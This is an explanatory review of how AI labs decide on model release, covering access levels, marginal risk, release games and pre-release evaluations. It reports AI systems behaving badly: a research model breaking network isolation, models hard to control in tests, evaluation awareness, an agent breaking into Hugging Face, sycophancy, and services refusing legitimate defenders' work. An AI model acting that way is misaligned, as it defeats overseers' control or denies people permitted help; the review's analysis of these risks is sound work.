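# Responsible deployment of AI research: how labs weigh benefits, risks and effects on society

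## What deploying AI research means and what a lab must weigh

Deployment is the step at which an AI system moves from research into real use, whether by the general public, a few selected customers or the staff of the company that built it. The companies that train the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are often called labs. Their research produces trained models that other people can use. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Responsible deployment concerns what a lab does with a model after training it.

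The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, distinguishes deploying a system from releasing a model. A lab deploys a system when it puts a model into use together with its interface, filters and tools. It releases a model when it gives others access to the model itself, over a connection or as a download. A lab can therefore deploy a system without releasing a model. Companies often use a system internally before releasing it to the public, and sometimes instead of releasing it, and outsiders know little about this internal deployment.

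A lab usually has several decisions to make: whether to release the system, to whom, in what form, with which safeguards, and when to withdraw it. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or identity checks. These choices affect one another. A lab that can monitor its users and cut off their access can accept the risk of offering a more capable model than a lab that plans to publish its model as a downloadable file.

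### A model is both a file and a tool

Shevlane (2022) explained in *Structured access* why the form of deployment matters so much. A trained model is information, which anyone who holds it can inspect, copy and pass on, but it is also a tool that people can run on suitable computers. A lab can hand over the file, or it can keep the file and let people use the model through a service that the lab controls. Shevlane calls the second option structured access. It allows the lab to monitor use, limit it or withdraw it.

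Shevlane thinks a lab cannot publish just enough of a model to allow only the good uses, because users know either too little to run the software or enough to run it for anything. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but withheld the code that produces text. Users couldn't generate replies without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of the model. A lab also cannot take back information it has shared, and recipients can pass it on. A hosted service avoids both problems as long as the lab also guards the weights, since anyone who can retrain a copy can remove the restraints built into the original.

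### Six levels of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the generative systems publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Researchers still start from her scheme. For example, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses it as background for a proposal that regulators, not developers, should run the tiers.

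A single product can be released at several levels at once. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to some organisations first and planned to unlock its advanced cyber functions in steps, as ITmedia NEWS reported in *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, described the model's rollout to paying ChatGPT users and to the API, the programming interface that lets other companies' software call a model. An unreleased OpenAI model is at the closed end and, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. The downloadable examples below come from Bengio and colleagues, and the fully open one, an older model, comes from Solaiman.

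| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | Everything, barring theft or an accident inside the company |
| Gradual or staged | Wider access or stronger versions, at intervals | The cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra | The next step; earlier steps only if the lab kept the weights |
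| Hosted | A chat window or app | GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT | Access for one user or for all, the filters, the model behind the window |
| Cloud or API | Requests sent through code, sometimes further training of the model | GPT-6 Astra through the API | The same, plus single functions such as further training |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 | Very little: hosting sites can delete their copies, but private copies remain |
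| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J | Very little, and others can rerun the training with changes |

The staged row does not quite belong on the same scale as the others, because a staged release can end at any of their levels. The lab gives access in steps, to more users or to stronger versions, with time between steps to look for harm. This depends on the lab keeping control of the weights in the meantime. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned publication of its weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. A lab can withdraw a hosted model more cleanly. Meta took down the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation.

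Open weights are trained model parameters that a developer publishes for download and cannot later recall. People often call such models open source, but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) points out that this label covers both of the last two rows, and that the benefits and risks depend on which components the developer publishes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that legal terms give little practical security once the weights are public, citing allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence forbade.

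Bengio and colleagues warn that distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can spread capabilities from models whose weights have not been published. If a lab later shuts down its service, student models that have already been trained will still work.

A system's place on the gradient affects outside scrutiny and the distribution of power as well as control. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, while closed ones leave a few wealthy companies to decide how a system behaves and whom it serves. Solaiman treats this concentration of power as a harm in itself, and notes that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work at large technology companies.

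### The harms, and the benefits that delay forgoes

Misuse is harm that someone intends. Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and criminal and state-linked groups use it in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal through many actions with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, which is a weaker finding than showing that the models gave such help.

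Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends. The system may invent a fact, write faulty code or, as an agent, do damage before a person can step in. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. That judgement may be becoming outdated. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, in IBTimes UK, relayed an Axios report in which insiders described some unreleased models as difficult, and at times impossible, to control in tests. The insiders are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the tests.

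Diffuse effects on society come from many people using a system as intended. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Dependence is another concern. AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show more loneliness and less social contact. Both misuse and ordinary use could affect public debate. In experiments, AI-written text can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, which helps propagandists but could also shift opinion when no propagandist is involved.

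The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A lab can address misuse by vetting customers, and malfunction by testing the system and keeping it away from tasks where errors would be especially harmful. These measures do little about a slow change in hiring or habits, because there is no single bad user to ban or bad answer to block. Bengio and colleagues say that layered safeguards mainly address accidents and malice.

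Labs often measure danger as marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If people can already find harmful instructions with a search engine, a model that repeats them adds little risk. But each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so small increases can compound. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, the risk ends up about 63% higher, even though each increase looked minor to the developer who judged it.

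A lab must weigh all this against the benefits that people go without while it waits. Some studies find that programmers with AI assistants finish certain tasks 20–30% faster. In some simulated cases AI systems diagnose more accurately than physicians, but Bengio and colleagues judge them not yet reliable enough for real clinics, so patients lose less from a delay than those results suggest. Open weights let people adapt models to minority languages or keep sensitive data on their own machines.

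Cybersecurity shows the difficulty best because the same skill produces both the benefit and the harm. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It also helped to build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The figures are OpenAI's own, and independent verification is limited. If they hold, keeping the model from defenders would have left those flaws in place, while giving it to everyone would have let attackers find them too. The lab's decision is then mostly about who gets the model and how soon.

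A lab that delays release also learns less. Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successive systems early to learn from real use and let society adapt. This is appealing because some things are very hard to learn any other way.

### One model from training to general release

When a lab finishes training a language model, it knows little about the model beyond its scores on the tests run during training. Some capabilities emerge unpredictably, and engineers cannot identify them just by inspecting the weights.

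The lab next tests the model through capability evaluations and red teaming. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully so that the lab can fix the faults. Suppose the evaluators find that Larch has a dangerous skill, writing working attacks on known software flaws, and the red team finds that its safeguards are weak, because testers overcome its refusals in one attempt out of five.

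A lab cannot conclude that nothing else is wrong. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure of some other kind, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). At a million conversations a day, that would mean about a thousand failures daily. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful, partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), and this may change how it behaves.

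The lab compares the results with its frontier safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. It may also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that Larch is safe enough for a stated use. When it releases Larch, it will publish a system card describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Then the lab's own engineers start using Larch on the company's code. They learn how it behaves over hours of work with real tools and permissions, which short tests don't show well. This internal use is already deployment, and it carries risk. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by IBTimes UK said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, as unwire.hk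 reported in *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

To limit access, the lab picks forty security firms and lets them use Larch only through an API. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber in a similar way. By default, requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved, and OpenAI monitors cyber tasks and checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. The lab learns from these forty firms what skilled outsiders want from Larch and how often the filters block legitimate work. It learns much less about careless or malicious users, because vetting was meant to keep them out.

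General release gives those users access to Larch. Some of them spend their days trying to get round filters like the one now placed on Larch's attack-writing skill. Others will find uses that nobody at the lab thought of, and failures too rare for any test to catch will appear. Release also starts to have diffuse effects, which the lab may never be able to trace. The lab can link a fraud to an account, but it can hardly tell whether an employer cancelled a graduate hire because of Larch.

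The lab keeps monitoring after release, and an update can require it to repeat the whole process. Partnership on AI, in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, advises developers to renew their checks when an update greatly expands what a model can do, for example by adding video to a text model. If problems arise, the lab can suspend an account, switch off a function or withdraw Larch altogether, though this would cause some disruption for customers who have built on it. Partnership on AI notes that if the lab had published the weights, it could not effectively shut down the systems that others had made from them. Across the whole sequence, the lab learns most from the steps that are hardest to reverse.

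### How labs came to work this way

Open publication was common until 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages and set off a debate about whether researchers should ever withhold their results. In 2020 OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 by letting only approved customers use it, through its own service. Shevlane attributes this partly to commerce and partly to fear of mass-produced disinformation. Companies began to write frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and twelve of them published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's pause came in 2026, as did Google's decision to keep Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now, which Digital Journal covered in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published that November, draws on more than two dozen sources who believed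 the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

### Kinds of evidence

A lab that has to decide about a real Larch can draw on several kinds of evidence, which answer different questions:

- Arguments and formal models: under what assumptions is it better to wait than to release?
- Tests before release: what can the model do, and do its safeguards hold, under conditions that the tester has arranged?
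- Trials with people: does access change what people manage to do, or what they believe? An uplift trial compares people working with an AI model against people working without it on the same task.
- Observation of systems in use: what do people do with the system once they have it, and how often does it go wrong?
- Case reports: what happened in one particular release or failure, and what did the lab know beforehand?
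- Surveys and audits of the labs: do companies do what their published policies promise?

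## Arguments and models for when to release

Whether a lab should delay releasing a model depends on what the lab and others would do with the extra time. The lab might find a fault in the model, and software companies might fix flaws that the model could be used to exploit. But a criminal group might get a comparable model elsewhere, in which case the delay would mostly hurt honest users. People who disagree about release tend to disagree about which of these would happen, and hardly anyone has data on it.

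### Release early and learn from use

In its 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues for iterative deployment. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to arrive as a sudden break. In that case, experience with current systems would teach little about AGI, and a lab could only practise for it by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says this is why it first held back GPT-2. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because a lab can make the next system safer by watching how people use and misuse the current one, and society gets time to adjust.

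The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts iterative deployment for now but rejects its assumption that progress will be smooth. He expects "phase changes", points between one model and the next at which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. Since AI is improving exponentially, a lab that responds only to harm it has already seen will respond too late. He also suspects that safety methods will fail around the time failure becomes dangerous, because growing capability causes both. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that in advance, and the staged release let OpenAI check while it could still switch the model off. He thinks iterative deployment is good only if the lab uses it partly to find out when to stop.

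He adds that a release has effects beyond teaching the lab about its model. ChatGPT drew money and attention to the whole field and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Other developers can copy a released model's abilities by distillation, and a lab that releases every model as soon as it is ready encourages its rivals to do the same.

OpenAI had already conceded part of this. It expects that some models may carry risks that are unacceptable even given their benefits. It might then limit a model to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed rather than the AI itself. It also calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. However, it doesn't explain how experience with one model would show that the next is too risky to release widely. To identify such models, it relies on its frontier safety framework, and therefore on the pre-release tests that real use was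 supposed to supplement.

The argument also works less well for faults that cause a disaster the first time they appear, because a lab can't learn from them before the harm is done. It works better for a fault like a chatbot flattering its users, which shows up many times a day and can be repaired with an update.

### Hold back until safety is shown

Some critics would put the burden of proof on the lab. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticizes five company documents, including the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. MIRI, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argues that the companies have no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk and that they fall short of what mature fields expect of a risk assessment. In those fields, the worst case is far smaller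 than extinction, and the thing being assessed cannot actively subvert the assessment.

Someone who accepts this, and who thinks a product with such stakes should meet at least the ordinary standard, will want labs to hold their models back. The main objection is that no lab could meet the standard before release, because trials without any failures can't rule out rare ones. A lab that waits for proof might wait indefinitely, and its rivals probably wouldn't wait.

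The critics can reply that if a product's safety is hard to show, the difficulty comes from the product and doesn't justify a lower standard. Delayed benefits usually still arrive, but nobody can reverse an extinction. I think this reasoning is right for a model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but much too strict for one that at worst writes bad code.

A developer's written promise not to release a high-risk model may not last. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change their safety frameworks, records one developer changing its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new rule allows release once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This rule is defensible, but its protection depends on how well the developer can measure whether its safeguards work.

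### Publish the weights

The case for open release rests on what people can do with a model once they have a copy. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set open-weight models apart: more people can get them, adapt them and run them on their own machines, while the developer can neither withdraw them nor see what users do. Scientists can repeat an old experiment with such a model, which they can't do after a company retires a hosted one. Users can also decide what behaviour is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues note limits to these benefits, for example that research on how a model acquired its biases also needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models often don't release.

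On the risks, they break the question of marginal risk into six steps and work through two examples:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Fake intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the threat? | Lone hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups |
| What is the risk without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
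| What defences exist? | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove known images, but the software has spread widely |
| What do open models add? | No known case of successful malicious use | Users can adapt a model to depict a particular person, with documented harm |
| How easily can new defences cope? | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Poorly, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
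| What does the analysis assume? | Defenders keep access to the best tools and use them | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for finding flaws and considerable for the images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six could show by itself that open models had raised the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the studies wrong.

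They reached their verdict on software flaws in February 2024, assuming that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber can help build working attacks on hundreds of Linux flaws, which puts that assumption in doubt, so anyone using the six steps today would have to redo the calculation.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why mistakes are more serious with open weights. Users can switch off any filter outside the model and train away its refusals. Thousands of modified text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model,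 which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Defenders of open release can answer that hosted models have weak safeguards too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and want analysts to compare open weights with actual hosted services. That is fair, but a lab can fix a faulty filter on its own service after release, which it can't do for weights that others have downloaded. A comparison made on the day of release misses this difference unless it also counts faults that people will discover later.

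### Two labs that each measure marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their six steps include no method for weighing risks against benefits and don't require anyone to coordinate. Without coordination, two careful labs can reach a bad result even if both measure marginal risk perfectly.

Suppose the lab that built Larch has one rival with a similar model. All the numbers here are invented:

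| Models released | Expected harm per month | Benefit per month | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| One | 25 | 10 | −15 |
| Both | 30 | 20 | −10 |

If the rival holds back, releasing Larch adds 20 units of harm and only 10 of benefit, so the lab should hold back as well. If the rival has already released its model, most people who want to do harm have a suitable model, so Larch adds 5 units of harm and 10 of benefit, and the lab should release it. The rival faces the same choice. If both release, they add 25 units of harm and 20 of benefit, which leaves the public worse off than if neither had.

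This can happen even though each lab counts all the harm and benefit to society and calculates them correctly, because the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If a lab thinks its rival will release with probability p, the harm it expects Larch to add is 20 − 15p, which falls below 10 once p exceeds two-thirds. Two labs that would both prefer to wait may therefore both release because each is fairly sure the other will.

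Once both labs have released their models, it is also hard to go back. A lab that withdraws its model alone gives up 10 units of benefit to prevent 5 of harm, so the two would have to withdraw together. If either has published its model's weights, even a joint withdrawal won't work.

Something like this reasoning is already company policy. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the policy research centre GovAI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. A company might, for example, weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI has said that it "may adjust" its requirements in such a case, after a rigorous check, according to AiNews. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and the example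 of Larch supports this, because holding it back after the rival has released would do more harm than good, but how the labs get into that position needs to change.

One remedy is an agreement that each lab will withhold its model as long as the other does, with some way to verify compliance. Another is a fixed baseline. If both labs compared the world with both models to the world with neither and split the added harm equally, each would count 12.5 units of harm against 10 of benefit and withhold its model. Baselines currently vary between companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, which judge systems against fixed criteria. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using existing models as the only baseline, especially for open weights, because the added risks would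 compound.

The trap doesn't always exist. If the two models served the same customers, the second might add only 4 units of benefit, and the lab should then hold Larch back whatever its rival did. If each model added 15 units, releasing both would be better than releasing neither. A lab that cites its competitors as a reason to release should therefore state how much benefit its own model adds, as well as how little harm.

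### Give defenders a head start

Differential access means deliberately giving defenders better or earlier access to a capability than attackers get. If labs refused everyone access, flaws like those GPT-6 Cyber found would go unrepaired, while a well-funded attacker might steal the model or build its own. Supporters therefore want labs to promote weak capabilities widely, vet the users of stronger ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few defenders.

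The main objection to giving selected defenders early access to a model is that they may be the wrong ones or may act too slowly. For example, large security firms could get the model while a hospital with one technician waits. The usual reply is to choose defenders whose work protects others, such as the makers of widely used software. How long the head start should last remains an open question.

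Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, tried to calculate this. They began with responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it later, typically after 90 days. This gives the maker time to repair the flaw before attackers learn of it. That head start disappears if attackers can find the same flaw with an AI model, so Landolt and colleagues propose delaying attackers' access to the model instead.

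Their model is what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and the others respond to it. The leader is the lab, and the other players are a defender and an attacker. The lab commits to a window, measured in weeks, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker stays on the previous one. With a window of zero, everyone gets the new model at once. The lab can also choose an embargo, which keeps both sides on the previous model. The defender and the attacker then compete for 48 weeks over one to three software flaws.

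The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and the patch protects a machine only after its owner installs it. The attacker has to find the flaw, or wait for the patch and work out the flaw from it, and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Each side attempts one step a week, and the AI model it has determines the chance of success. A working exploit does up to one unit of damage each week it is used, and less as more owners install the patch. Landolt and colleagues assume installation takes nine weeks, based on an industry average of about 63 days for repairs.

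#### Why the gap matters more than the level

A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with the success rates that Landolt and colleagues used, gives the following averages when both sides have the same model:

| Model that both sides hold | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | All machines have the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
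| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks | 44 weeks |
| o4-mini | 23 weeks | 21 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks | 19 weeks |

Better models speed up both attackers and defenders, but owners install patches no faster, so the time between a working exploit and full protection grows from about 4 weeks to about 12. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changed, going from −13.79 to −13.22, where zero means no damage or costs. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place.

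If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender ships a patch after about 10 weeks, before the attacker finishes writing an exploit at about 12 weeks. In the full game, this gap in access improved the defender's welfare to −9.47 and cut the frequency of attacks to 0.26.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the race to the defender's longer list of steps. The table suggests this is only part of the explanation. The defender ships first on average with the two oldest models, and the attacker does so only with the later ones, whose estimated skill at writing exploits rose fastest. A model that improved mainly at writing and testing patches might help defenders even if everyone got it on the same day. Their sensitivity analysis supports this, since those two skills had the most influence on the defender's welfare.

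#### The lab's choice, and how far to trust it

Landolt and colleagues define the lab's payoff as the defender's welfare minus a delay penalty of 0.05 for each week the lab keeps the model from attackers. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners first, the best window when there were two flaws was 24 weeks. It improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release, with a delay penalty of 1.2. An embargo would have incurred a penalty of 2.4 without creating any gap.

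Nobody has measured the weekly success rates behind these results, so Landolt and colleagues had one language model, GPT-5.1, estimate them from published benchmark results and the models' system cards. GPT-5.1 made the estimates in five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Landolt and colleagues then drew 150 sets of rates for each step from one model to its successor, varying the rates about as much as the estimates differed across the five roles. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the step.

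This result is weaker support than it sounds because the design of the game made some advantage almost certain. One side's loss is the other's gain, so holding the attacker back cannot worsen the defender's position in the contest. Early access can lose only if the gain is smaller than the harm from delay, and Landolt and colleagues had no data on that harm. They picked a value for it from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. The 80% to 95% is therefore the share of draws in which early access wins at that chosen value, not the probability that early access is right.

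The panel is also a weak source because one model, GPT-5.1, plays all five roles. The roles share that model's mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty. If GPT-5.1 overrates every model's skill at writing patches, varying each rate separately around its estimates will not reveal the error. Landolt and colleagues answer that the estimates affect how much protection the gap gives, but not whether it gives any. This is a reasonable defence of early access in general, but it gives little support to a window of 24 weeks.

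The best window also depends on the number of flaws. All the draws used a single flaw, which gave a median window of 12 weeks for Mythos Preview. With two flaws, the best window doubled. The computation becomes too large beyond three flaws, but Mozilla repaired 271 in Firefox during the real early access. A lab can't use the game to determine what window would suit hundreds of flaws and thousands of separate defenders.

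Landolt and colleagues also assume that the lab counts all damage to the defender as its own loss, which a company under commercial pressure wouldn't do. They acknowledge that a real lab might choose too short a window for this reason. In their game, the attacker has only last year's model until the window closes, because it can't steal the new one and no rival lab offers it anything comparable.

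### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, does not assume that attackers must wait for a lab to release its model. Some people can get a substitute through theft, distillation, their own research or a foreign release, so withholding delays only those who can't. If states and organised criminals find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding may delay the defenders for longer than the attackers the lab was worried about.

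Commey gives each group a rate λ at which its members obtain an adequate substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years. After t years, a share e^(−λt) of the group still has no substitute, and a release would bring something new to that share. In his illustrative starting case, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so after one year 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, a release at that point would add more for the defenders.

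This depends on how quickly each group finds substitutes. If attackers take five years on average and defenders take eight months, a release adds nearly four times as much for attackers as for defenders after one year. Attackers may also gain more even if they find substitutes faster, provided the model is far better at attack than at defence. Opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but won't go looking for one, gain more than either group. They have almost no substitutes, so an open release gives them nearly the full capability.

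Under the same approach, a head start helps only if the chosen defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before public release. With Commey's starting rates, in which those defenders need about five months on average, a 24-week head start would succeed about 58% of the time. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, even an endless head start would succeed only one time in nine. A lab therefore can't judge a head start by its length alone, and has to know how quickly its partners turn access into installed patches.

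There is a little evidence on how fast substitutes appear. Commey cites a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The 24-week window falls inside that range. However, the institute had few long tests, and a comparable model being available to download doesn't mean anyone has used it in an attack.

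#### What would reverse the result

Commey compares four policies: keeping control of the model, giving defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing them at once with safeguards, and publishing them with almost none. In the baseline case, the head start ranks first, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. The best head start is 1.72 years, but Commey capped it at two and warns against treating the figure as advice. In Commey's model, safeguards on open weights are worthwhile even though experts can remove them, because they deter many opportunists. But they can do more harm than good if they obstruct enough legitimate work.

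He then ran 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, control in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These are shares of the combinations he chose to try, and he does not treat them as probabilities. When he widened the ranges, control was best almost as often as release with safeguards (32.3% against 33.4%).

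How often control wins depends on several inputs, each of which the next table compares in the lowest and highest quarters of its range:

| Input | Control is best, lowest quarter | Control is best, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by opportunists | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Wider benefits of release, such as privacy and competition | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
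| Expected loss if the controlled system itself fails | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access matter more here than how soon sophisticated attackers could have an equivalent model, which is the usual basis for arguing against withholding. A lab could agree that a foreign state will soon have such a model and still have good reason to withhold its own, if it expects enough casual misuse. It could also believe that withholding works but still release its model because the benefits are large.

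Commercial motives can lead a lab to restrict a model or to release its weights. Commey points out that a company gains subscriptions and usage data from a hosted model whether or not its restrictions make anyone safer. Another company may publish weights to undercut a competitor's product while other people are harmed by misuse. A lab's preference is therefore weak evidence about which policy is best for everyone else.

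Restrictions can hold up defenders, as they did after an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download, in July 2026. Its staff tried to use commercial AI services to reconstruct the attack, but the services refused because the requests contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Commey suggests that hosted services keep their safeguards, and that important defenders keep a vetted model of their own or arrange emergency access in advance. He doesn't claim that open weights would have prevented the break-in, and nobody knows how often services refuse defenders in this way.

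Nobody has measured most of what Commey's model needs, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, and how many people would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Labs could collect some of the other data themselves by recording when their early partners installed patches, how many machines those patches protected, and how often filters blocked legitimate security work. He argues that without such records, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave those partners a real head start or never protected anyone.

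## Tests of a model before release

A lab can't observe most of the rates in Commey's model before release, but it can test its own AI model. The results determine how the lab classifies the AI model under its frontier safety framework, and therefore how strong the safeguards must be.

### From a threat to a threshold

Testers start with a specific threat, because nobody can measure danger in general. In biology, for example, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects such a novice to struggle mainly with laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how that people learn at the bench and rarely write down). OpenAI therefore asks the model about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong and treats good answers as a proxy for useful help, since it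 can't run a test in which someone makes a pathogen.

The testers then try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A low score may mean that the model lacks a skill, or that the testers gave it a bad prompt, too few tools or too little time. A model may also refuse a question it could answer, so OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound. For some of the most sensitive tests, it uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals.

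Finally, the lab compares the score with a threshold. OpenAI takes three of the four thresholds below from the 80th percentile of human experts, and the one for tacit knowledge from the experts' most common answers:

| Test of laboratory skill | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, partly with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
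| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution. Astra refused about 27% of the tacit knowledge questions and would have failed that test if refusals counted as wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out. Astra would still pass under that method, with a score of about 86%.

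The thresholds are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. The three percentile figures come from groups of 36, 19 and 12 experts. A model that beats experts at answering questions also won't necessarily make a beginner competent. OpenAI thinks two of the four tests may be saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart.

Thresholds are even harder to set for the next level, "Critical", which in biology includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. OpenAI used four tests of biological design, and set most of the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four tests. The company calls these thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. That is reasonable for new tests, but thresholds don't restrain a lab if it sets or changes them after seeing the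 scores.

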